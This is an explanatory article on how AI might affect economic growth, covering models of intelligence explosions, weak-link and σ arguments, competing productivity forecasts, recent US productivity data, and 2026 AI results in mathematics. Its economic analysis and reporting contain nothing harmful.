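The efficiency condition is the less certain of the two. The computing needed for a given result has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives the r of 1.07 in the table. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations across the published ranges for each input, and both conditions held in 49% of them, a share that Tadepalli warns is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the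 fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the final training of models used 10%. Chan and colleagues report that software improvements alone probably cannot cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Nobody knows whether they do, and small tests predict what will work at full scale only some of the time.

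Even a self-sustaining loop might stay inside the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI can improve itself quickly on narrow tasks because a computer can check the results at once, but little of that gain may reach work whose results take months to judge. The economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips, would then be weak too. For now, the leading AI companies fund much of their spending with money from investors who expect that output.

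## The case that the hardest tasks keep growth gradual

Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly can agree that it is improving fast, because their argument is about the work it leaves undone. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of its rubber seals, known as O-rings. The shuttle launched in record cold, and the seals turned brittle and leaked. It was destroyed even though its other parts were sound. The economist Michael Kremer drew partly on the accident for a theory of economic development that he published in 1993.

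A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the whole process. To sell a phone, a company has to design, manufacture and market it and get it into shops, and failure at any step destroys much of the value of the others. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones said that strengthening 17 links out of 20 without limit can have modest effects, because the other three still limit the result. Research has weak links too. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, as Jones notes, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

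### What free software would add to GDP

How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if some tasks cost nothing. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of a single task makes total output unlimited.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks worth a share s of GDP while everything else stays the same. Output is multiplied by

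(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because the exponent is then 1 and the economy behaves like a job done in stages, one after another. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so it is like a stage that takes 2% of the time. If a machine starts to do that stage instantly, the job takes 98% as long and output rises by about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti also consider a larger case: all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer. They assume this work earns half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in all this work raises GDP by 19% (their paper gives 18%), which equals about nine years of ordinary growth at 2% a year.

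| σ | Gain in GDP from free software | Gain in GDP from free computer-based work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so they assume that the people who used to do the computer-based work stop producing anything. Those people would probably move into the remaining jobs. If they did them as well as the people already there, the output of those jobs would rise by half, and the total gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 78% instead of 19%. The real figure would lie somewhere between, because people may be less productive in a new job, such as an accountant who becomes an electrician. The simulations that Jones and Tonetti run later in the paper let workers move between tasks.

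### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and it is now called Baumol's cost disease. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages, and schools have to raise pay or lose their teachers. But a teacher still teaches one class at a time, so schooling becomes more expensive relative to factory goods.

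The effect on growth can be large. Suppose half of all spending goes to a sector whose productivity rises 7% a year and half to one that never improves. Overall productivity grows 3.5% a year at first. With a σ of 0.5, the improving sector's share of spending falls to about a third after twenty years and a fifth after forty. Overall growth falls to about 2.4% and then 1.4%, even though the improving sector still gains 7% a year. Aghion and colleagues applied this idea to AI and concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential work that is hard to improve.

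Computers have become enormously more powerful, yet their share of American private-sector income has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti count this as evidence that σ is well below 1.

### Simulating the next fifty years

Before forecasting growth, Jones and Tonetti measured the effect of past automation. In their model, a firm automates a task once a machine costs no more than a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker hardly does. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the private sector's TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

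The model then simulates the future with a feedback loop like the economic loop of Davidson and colleagues. As machines improve, they take over more tasks in both research and ordinary production, but weak links slow the loop down.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of past automation across the private sector. In version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, annual growth in this case rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant 2% growth.

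In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The starting rate is twice the long-run American rate, so growth would have to rise far above its historical rate before the rest of the forecast applies.

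Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest some that may need people for decades, including rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth ends up close to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. But if AI continues the past pattern, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so people could not tell from growth figures which one the economy was on.

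The results changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the gain in income by 2060, if past patterns continued, at 19% in the January version and 13% in the March version. In the slides for the May talk, Jones raised projected growth in 2040 from nearly 10% to 13% for the case where the whole economy improves like computers. The gap between the two scenarios is far larger than any of these revisions.

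Jones thinks gradual change can still be large. In his talk, he used self-driving cars as an example of a technology that took more than twenty years to arrive after a 2005 race, but he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links could bring harm sooner than benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link.

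### The automation rate and the choice of σ

The simulations depend heavily on how fast machines have taken over tasks, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry, including only tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. ChatGPT then estimated how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade. Averaged across the private sector, its estimates put the machine share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. This implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a pace that halves the human share about every 40 years.

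Nobody knows how accurate these answers are. In January, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate were half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding would almost vanish. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show how consistent ChatGPT is but could not reveal an error it makes every time.

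Their σ of 0.3 comes from a review of many studies of how easily machines replace workers. Other recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that all these estimates are upper limits, because firms in the data could also automate new tasks, which makes replacement look easier than it is within a fixed set of tasks.

Growth eventually explodes in the model if a measure of the feedback loop's strength exceeds 1, a condition much like that of Davidson and colleagues. The measure is 0.95 in the future that continues past patterns. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it, and using a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3, with the same automation rate, gives about 1.3. Growth would then explode in both futures, though still after a long delay in the one that continues past patterns.

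A later calculation moves σ the other way. According to Conversable Economist, in the published version of Jones's essay GDP rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2. With 0.3, the gain would be 35%. The data aren't precise enough to choose between the two values.

### Weak links inside research

Benjamin Jones (2025) asks the same question about research, where the outcome might be a better drug or a more efficient solar cell. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, he reduces the effect of AI on any field to three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI does, how well it does them relative to its cost, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

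His growth equation describes a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among its tasks as well as it can. Written in terms of σ, it is

speed of progress = constant × D / [γ × a^(1−σ) + (1−γ) × h^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

D is the budget and γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that AI does. A unit of work costs *a* when AI does it and *h* when a person does it. Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with θ (theta) instead of σ, where θ = (σ − 1)/σ. His usual value, θ = −1, corresponds to σ = 0.5.

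If AI becomes free, a is zero, so the first term in the brackets disappears and the denominator shrinks to h × (1−γ)^(1/(1−σ)). If people did all the work, the denominator would be h. Dividing h by the smaller denominator gives the speed-up over all-human research, which is 1 / (1−γ)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks AI does for free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
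| Nine-tenths | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

With the strictest bottlenecks, where σ is near 0, free AI at half the tasks lets the laboratory spend twice as much on the other half, which doubles progress. At a σ of 0.5, the abundance of the free tasks also makes up for some of the scarcity elsewhere, which doubles progress again.

The examples in Benjamin Jones's paper start from laboratories that already spend a third of their budgets on machines, buildings and materials. The same rule gives the same speed-ups as the paper in the three cases below if 1−γ is replaced by the share of today's budget that still goes on human tasks. With σ at 0.5, making everything except human labour free leaves two-thirds of the budget, so progress is 1 / (2/3)², or 2.25, times as fast. If AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, half the budget remains and progress is 4 times as fast. If it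 takes over nine-tenths, one-fifteenth remains and progress is 225 times as fast.

Automating research would speed up progress most if AI were free. Otherwise, the gain depends heavily on the quality of the machines. Taking over a task adds nothing if a machine does it at the same cost as a person. Benjamin Jones calculates that if machines did half of all research tasks today, and then took over the rest with their current average advantage over people, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast, even with no human researchers left.

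He applies the result to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If σ is 0.5, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that human researchers do now, however capable it is. If AI took over 60% of those tasks, it would also need machines about 100 times as productive as today's, and if it took over 80%, about 10 times. Extending AI to more tasks is therefore more promising than improving it at the tasks it already does. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Benjamin Jones sees the most room for a speed-up in fields that need few experiments. These figures describe the initial jump, and later gains would be smaller if ideas in the field kept getting harder to find.

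As evidence on σ, Benjamin Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of fields of science and technology. They found σ below 1 in every field, with a typical value of about 0.5. The study measured how the abilities of people on a team combine, so applying it to people and machines requires assuming that their abilities combine in a similar way. Jones also gives an example from his own work. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy does not advance thousands of times faster than it used to.

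Even when one field advances quickly, growth across the economy depends on its slowest fields. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because progress within each field also depends on its slowest tasks. Similarly, someone whose cancer is cured can still die of heart disease, so a much longer life requires progress against many illnesses at once.

Even a moderate acceleration would matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

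### The critics' replies

Some critics accept the weak-link math but object to what the models assume about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that little in the Jones and Tonetti model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because that would be most profitable.

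The incentive is real, and Charles Jones agrees that weak links earn high returns. But firms have always had reasons to automate expensive work, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects their efforts. Coey's objection therefore depends on AI making it easier than before to direct research at tasks that are hard to automate. It may do so, since a system that can learn many kinds of work is easier to redirect than a machine built for one.

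Coey also argues that AI may change how discoveries are made, so a model fitted to several decades of data could miss what has happened in the last three to five years. Scientists with AI may search old results better and choose their experiments more carefully. Better AI also speeds up work on AI itself, but the model cannot represent this loop separately because it treats all ideas as one stock. Coey proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers, unlike those of people, would grow with investment. But the model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they can do cheaply enough, so digital workers would change the forecast only if they could do the tasks that machines now do badly. Coey does not build an alternative model and concedes that criticising a model is much easier than building one.

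The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about dates. The blogger expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest case, and expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. The blogger believes putting these assumptions into the Jones and Tonetti model would produce growth close to this forecast.

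That is probably right about the model, which assumes that machines improve equally fast at every task. In a real economy, machines would improve slowly at some tasks even after full automation, and σ would still determine how much those tasks held back the rest. The blog's author expects limits on energy, for example, and Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create more land or natural resources.

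The main evidence for the early date is METR's finding that AI completes longer and longer tasks. The tests cover work on a computer, so they cannot support the author's extension of the trend to physical work by robots. Still, the data behind the Jones and Tonetti estimates end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of this work. Their fastest case is calibrated to an industry where machines took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Tadepalli estimates that the share of AI research that only people can do falls by 69% each year. The two figures measure different things, but they are so far apart that the history of computers cannot be used to set an upper limit on the speed of automation.

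### What data would settle σ

An experiment could measure σ directly. Benjamin Jones suggests choosing a research outcome, listing the tasks that lead to it, and varying the work put into some of them to see how the outcome changes. Suppose AI did for free the tasks that take up a third of a laboratory's budget, and the laboratory spent the savings on its other tasks. Progress would speed up about 1.5 times if σ were near 0, 2.25 times if it were 0.5 and 3.4 times if it were 2/3. A randomised trial across enough laboratories could distinguish between these values of σ if it ran long enough for the laboratories to hire and reorganise.

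Existing tests of AI supply only part of this. PaperBench, a 2025 test, split the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks and compared AI with people on success and time. Results like these can show which tasks AI does and at what cost. To estimate σ, researchers would also have to vary the effort on each task and measure the final result.

Researchers could also estimate σ from spending records. If σ is 0.5 and AI becomes ten times cheaper at tasks that make up a third of a laboratory's spending, their share should fall to about 14%. If σ is above 1, their share should rise. The comparison has to cover the same tasks throughout, because AI's total share can also grow when it takes over new work. Laboratories would therefore need to record spending task by task, and Cunningham and colleagues could not find published figures even for AI companies'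 total spending on running AI researchers.

The answer will probably differ between fields, since mathematicians can check an AI's proof without waiting for cells to grow, as biologists often must. For the economy as a whole, measuring how fast machines take over tasks is as urgent as measuring σ. Researchers could visit a sample of workplaces every year and record which tasks machines do. Their records would replace ChatGPT's account of past decades and show whether the rate has risen since 2023.

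## The case that research is not the main channel, and the case for small gains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, disagrees with Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, who all expect AI to do most of its good through research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), the group accepts that machines that did all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. It argues that the same machines would add more by doing ordinary work, such as serving customers or running companies' computer systems.

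### Research's share of past growth

US labour productivity (output per hour worked) rose about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and TFP growth supplied about 0.8 percentage points of that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits about 0.2 points to privately funded research. Public research has a much smaller budget, but its results probably spread more widely, and Epoch AI credits it with another 0.2 points, based on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Formal research therefore explains about half of TFP growth and a fifth of labour productivity growth.

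Roughly half of the growth in labour productivity came from capital deepening, which gave each worker more machines, buildings and software. Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and capital deepening likewise contributed about five times as much to productivity growth as private research did.

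This accounting is weak because it treats capital deepening as separate from research. That is reasonable for a single year, but over decades extra machines add less and less output unless new ideas improve them. If each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1.5%, as in the models of Davidson and colleagues, research would account for about 0.6 of the 1.9 points, or nearly a third. Some of the know-how that spreads between firms also began as research.

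Research may have further benefits that the statistics miss. A discovery also helps the inventor's rivals and customers, so firms may spend far less on research than it is worth to society. Epoch AI finds this plausible but doubts that it changes the conclusion, since TFP varies between countries and periods for many reasons other than research. It adds that even if research drove all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%.

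That comparison makes research look less valuable than it is, because the two increases cost very different amounts. By Epoch AI's own figures, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If research spending were all wages, an extra dollar of research would eventually raise output about ten times as much as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. Under Epoch AI's preferred estimate, in which a given percentage increase in research raises output about a fifth as much as the same increase in labour, the extra dollar would still raise output about four times as much. The first AI workers would therefore do the most good in research. Epoch AI's case is stronger when AI workers are very plentiful, because research is a small activity and its returns diminish quickly. Companies might also have good reason to use AI elsewhere from the start because, as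 Epoch AI explains, a firm keeps only part of the value of its research.

### What medical scientists do all day

Epoch AI also doubts that AI could take over research before it takes over most other work. It examined 14 tasks that O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judged which need only language, logic or mathematics. Six do, including writing papers, applying for grants and teaching. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug doses and manufacturing methods does. The most important task is following safety procedures with toxic materials, and others include preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Epoch AI expects AI to take over a wide range of routine jobs before it can do the whole of a medical scientist's job.

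The classification is Epoch AI's own guesswork, although OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave similar results when Epoch AI asked it to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. Part of the classification is also dated. Epoch AI marked planning a study as beyond pure reasoning because it takes long projects and coordination with other people, and AI has become much better at long projects since 2025. Handling tissue samples, however, still takes hands or a capable robot.

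AI will probably take over work in a different order in different fields. Mathematicians, for example, don't need a laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by US Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI already seems to be speeding up research. Medicine is much more likely to follow the order that Epoch AI describes, in which case people would live through large changes in employment before they saw most of the promised cures.

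Epoch AI expects the need for experiments, which Chan and colleagues also raise, to limit research on AI itself. Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest improvement in software, each about three- to fourfold a year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Nobody has a good estimate of the equivalent figure for AI researchers and experiments, but if it were similar, a loop of software improvements on a fixed stock of chips would fade before efficiency had risen tenfold.

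### Machines that make more machines

Economic theory partly supports Epoch AI's view. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), compares an economy where machines can do all production work with one where they can do only the research.

In the simplest version of the first economy,

Y = A × K + B × L

Output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is what one machine makes in a year and B is what one worker makes. In today's economy an extra machine is worth less if nobody is available to run it, but here machines run without workers. Suppose each machine makes goods worth 30% of its own cost every year and its owner spends half of the proceeds on new machines. The stock of machines then grows 15% a year, before wear and tear, and total output eventually grows at the same pace. This growth requires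 no new ideas. If technology also keeps raising A, the growth rate itself rises.

Land and raw materials would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek estimate that land and raw materials earn less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% while machines did everything else, long-run growth would equal TFP growth divided by 0.05, so TFP growth of 1% a year would make output grow 20% a year. In an economy like today's, where machines and buildings earn a third of income and the workforce is constant, the same TFP growth would make output grow 1.5% a year. If some resource had no good substitute, growth would eventually stop, but Trammell and Korinek think that limit is far away. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the ground in sunlight.

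Automating research alone has a much less certain effect. If β is 3 and the population grows 1% a year, long-run growth in income per person rises only from a third of a percent to half a percent a year, because people are still needed to make things. Growth could still be much faster for a while. If AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and installed capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

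The effect could also be explosive if discovery in most fields got harder as slowly as it has in computer chips, or it could be close to zero. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit until a rival overtakes it, and very fast invention would shorten that period. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Aghion and colleagues in which automating part of research lowers growth because firms have less reason to invest in the rest.

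The finding for production is firm only once machines can replace workers throughout the economy, and weak links are the main reason to doubt that this will happen soon. The two channels may also not be separate. Trammell and Korinek point out that even a temporary burst of automated research could lead to earlier development of the machines that automate production.

### Acemoglu's calculation and a reply

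Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects AI to make very little difference to growth over the next ten years. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), first released in 2024, uses Hulten's theorem to calculate the productivity gain from AI as the share of GDP in the tasks it affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, if office cleaning makes up 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by about 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

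Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula for AI's effect on productivity but choose different values from the research literature. The formula multiplies four numbers: the share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the tasks' cost.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
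|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's published upper limit is 0.66%. He suspects even that is too high, because the early studies of AI at work covered tasks that are easy to learn.

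The two forecasts differ almost tenfold, and the first row accounts for about a threefold difference. Acemoglu's figure counts tasks that AI could make much quicker. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. The 23% in the second row is an estimate for computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall 22% a year, which raises the figure to about 50% in ten years. For labour savings, they add a study of programmers to the studies of writers and customer service staff that Acemoglu averaged. Across the values they consider defensible, the gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

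The savings in both columns come from experiments published in 2023, when AI could suggest a reply to a customer or help with a short piece of writing or code. AI now finishes much longer tasks by itself, so the figures probably understate what it can save today.

Other forecasts by similar methods mostly fall between these two. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 American industries and estimates a gain of up to 0.9 points. Economists at the Canadian bank BMO report that in early 2026 Anthropic cut its estimate of the gain in American labour productivity growth from 1.8 points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. They also report that most private forecasts are only 0.1 to 0.3.

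Neither Acemoglu nor Aghion and Bunel count AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, because the effect on research could matter more than the effects he analyses. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge the gap and say their estimate may be a lower bound. They expect the gains from production to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas faster research would raise growth permanently. Their estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year would leave productivity about 7% higher after ten years.

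Some gains that sound small are large if they come quickly. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford academic argues that AI might double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking. The academic expects that this would raise total output by "only 20 percent", because these sectors make up about a fifth of the American and British economies. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8% a year, which would almost double today's growth rate. The 20% gain is also about 30 times Acemoglu's estimate.

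### Why the productivity figures can't settle it yet

American productivity growth has picked up. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reported the same release in more detail, says growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

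That increase of 0.7 points matches the forecast by Aghion and Bunel, but it started too early for AI to be the obvious cause. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago dates the faster trend to the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and when spending on AI was still small. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson suggests that a wave of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic may have started it, though AI could be adding to it now. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, also concluded that AI was not the driver so far, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026).

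Broader measures of productivity look weaker. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* contrasts solid gains in output per hour with modest growth in the bank's own index of total factor productivity. Adjusted for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment, that index rose just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, as Philip Luck notes in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

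Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and then let the surplus shrink, so output per hour rose without new technology. Industries that had held on to the most workers later cut hours the most. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours the most or had faster productivity growth. However, the industry figures stop in 2024, and much of the spending on AI came later. Syverson used figures up to 2025 and found that productivity improved more in sectors with more AI, but the link was weak enough that it could be chance. Much of the weakness is due to retail, which uses little AI but improved a lot.

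Evidence from firms is mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, though executives have a reason to do this when investors are enthusiastic about AI. Carollo and colleagues report that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all, and they judge its effect on national productivity to be small so far. Acemoglu would expect such limited use, but if the gains turn out to be large, most of them are still to come.

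Low productivity figures would not rule out a large effect either. When a firm pays staff to redesign its work around AI, the statistics count their wages as a cost but do not count the new way of working as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the firm benefits from the unrecorded asset. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Syverson's work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that the low phase could last well over a decade for other technologies.

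The figures are also noisy compared with the effects in dispute. The November release raised the growth rate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. That 0.7-point revision to a single quarter is as big as the yearly gain Aghion and Bunel forecast and ten times Acemoglu's, so a gain as small as Acemoglu's would not be visible in these data. A gain of the size Aghion and Bunel expect should become visible in time, especially if TFP rises along with output per hour and the industries that use AI most pull ahead of others. Even so, in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added a boost from AI to its growth forecast for the first time. Luck estimates that if the recent gains turn out to be temporary, federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years.

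### What economists expect by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with very accurate forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026.

Economists gave a 14% chance, on average, that AI progress by 2030 would be closest to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive and outperforms every software engineer, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI runs laboratories semi-independently and finishes coding jobs that would take a person five days. Economists gave the two scenarios a combined 61% and AI experts gave them 62%, so the groups hardly differed on the prospects for AI itself.

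Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was specified. Both figures are for total GDP, so growth per person would be lower if the population grew. By 2050 the difference would make the economy about 25% larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. American growth last averaged more than 3.5% over a decade from 1992 to 2001.

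Economists explained that past technologies took decades to raise productivity, that human labour would hold back some sectors, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Some expected an ageing population and trade wars to cancel part of the gain. Several noted that no rich country has sustained growth above 10%. The economists also agreed that AI could add most to GDP by speeding up scientific research, which is the opposite of Epoch AI's view.

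For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed put an 80% chance on growth between 1% and 7% a year. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so economists might now put the chance of the rapid scenario above 14%. That alone would not change the 3.5% forecast, which already assumes rapid progress.

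## How much of research AI can do in 2026

Forecasts of explosive growth and modest growth start from different guesses about how much research AI can take over. Evidence from 2026 can replace some of that guesswork, though the answer varies greatly between fields. AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics. In biology it finds promising leads, but people still do the laboratory work to test them.

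### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI has gone furthest in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can calculate and how many steps they need. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, presents new results that an internal version of its Astra model found on ten open problems. At the company's prices, the computing used to find the solutions would cost about $200 a problem, a few hours of a mathematician's pay. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

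On 6 October, OpenAI made a far larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model made headway on roughly 9% of the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Without them, outsiders can't tell what sorts of problems the model still can't solve.

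Lean proofs back about 42% of the main results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those 17 manuscripts are only about 2% of the total, but mathematicians had barely started reading them all. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his specialty, and thought seven were relevant.

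Later that month, on 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theoretical computer scientists had built on for decades. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a list of variables so that a long set of three-part conditions all hold. It holds that the hardest cases need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found its own algorithm ten days earlier, with no human input.

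On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the still unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP. The proofs show that any method of computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this since the late 1970s.

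The best-known result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how prime numbers spread along the number line. Alpöge worked with Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*.

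Alpöge's announcement, which thezvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an unusually clear account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A person still chose the problem and the approach, but contributed less as the work went on.

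### Why these fields went first

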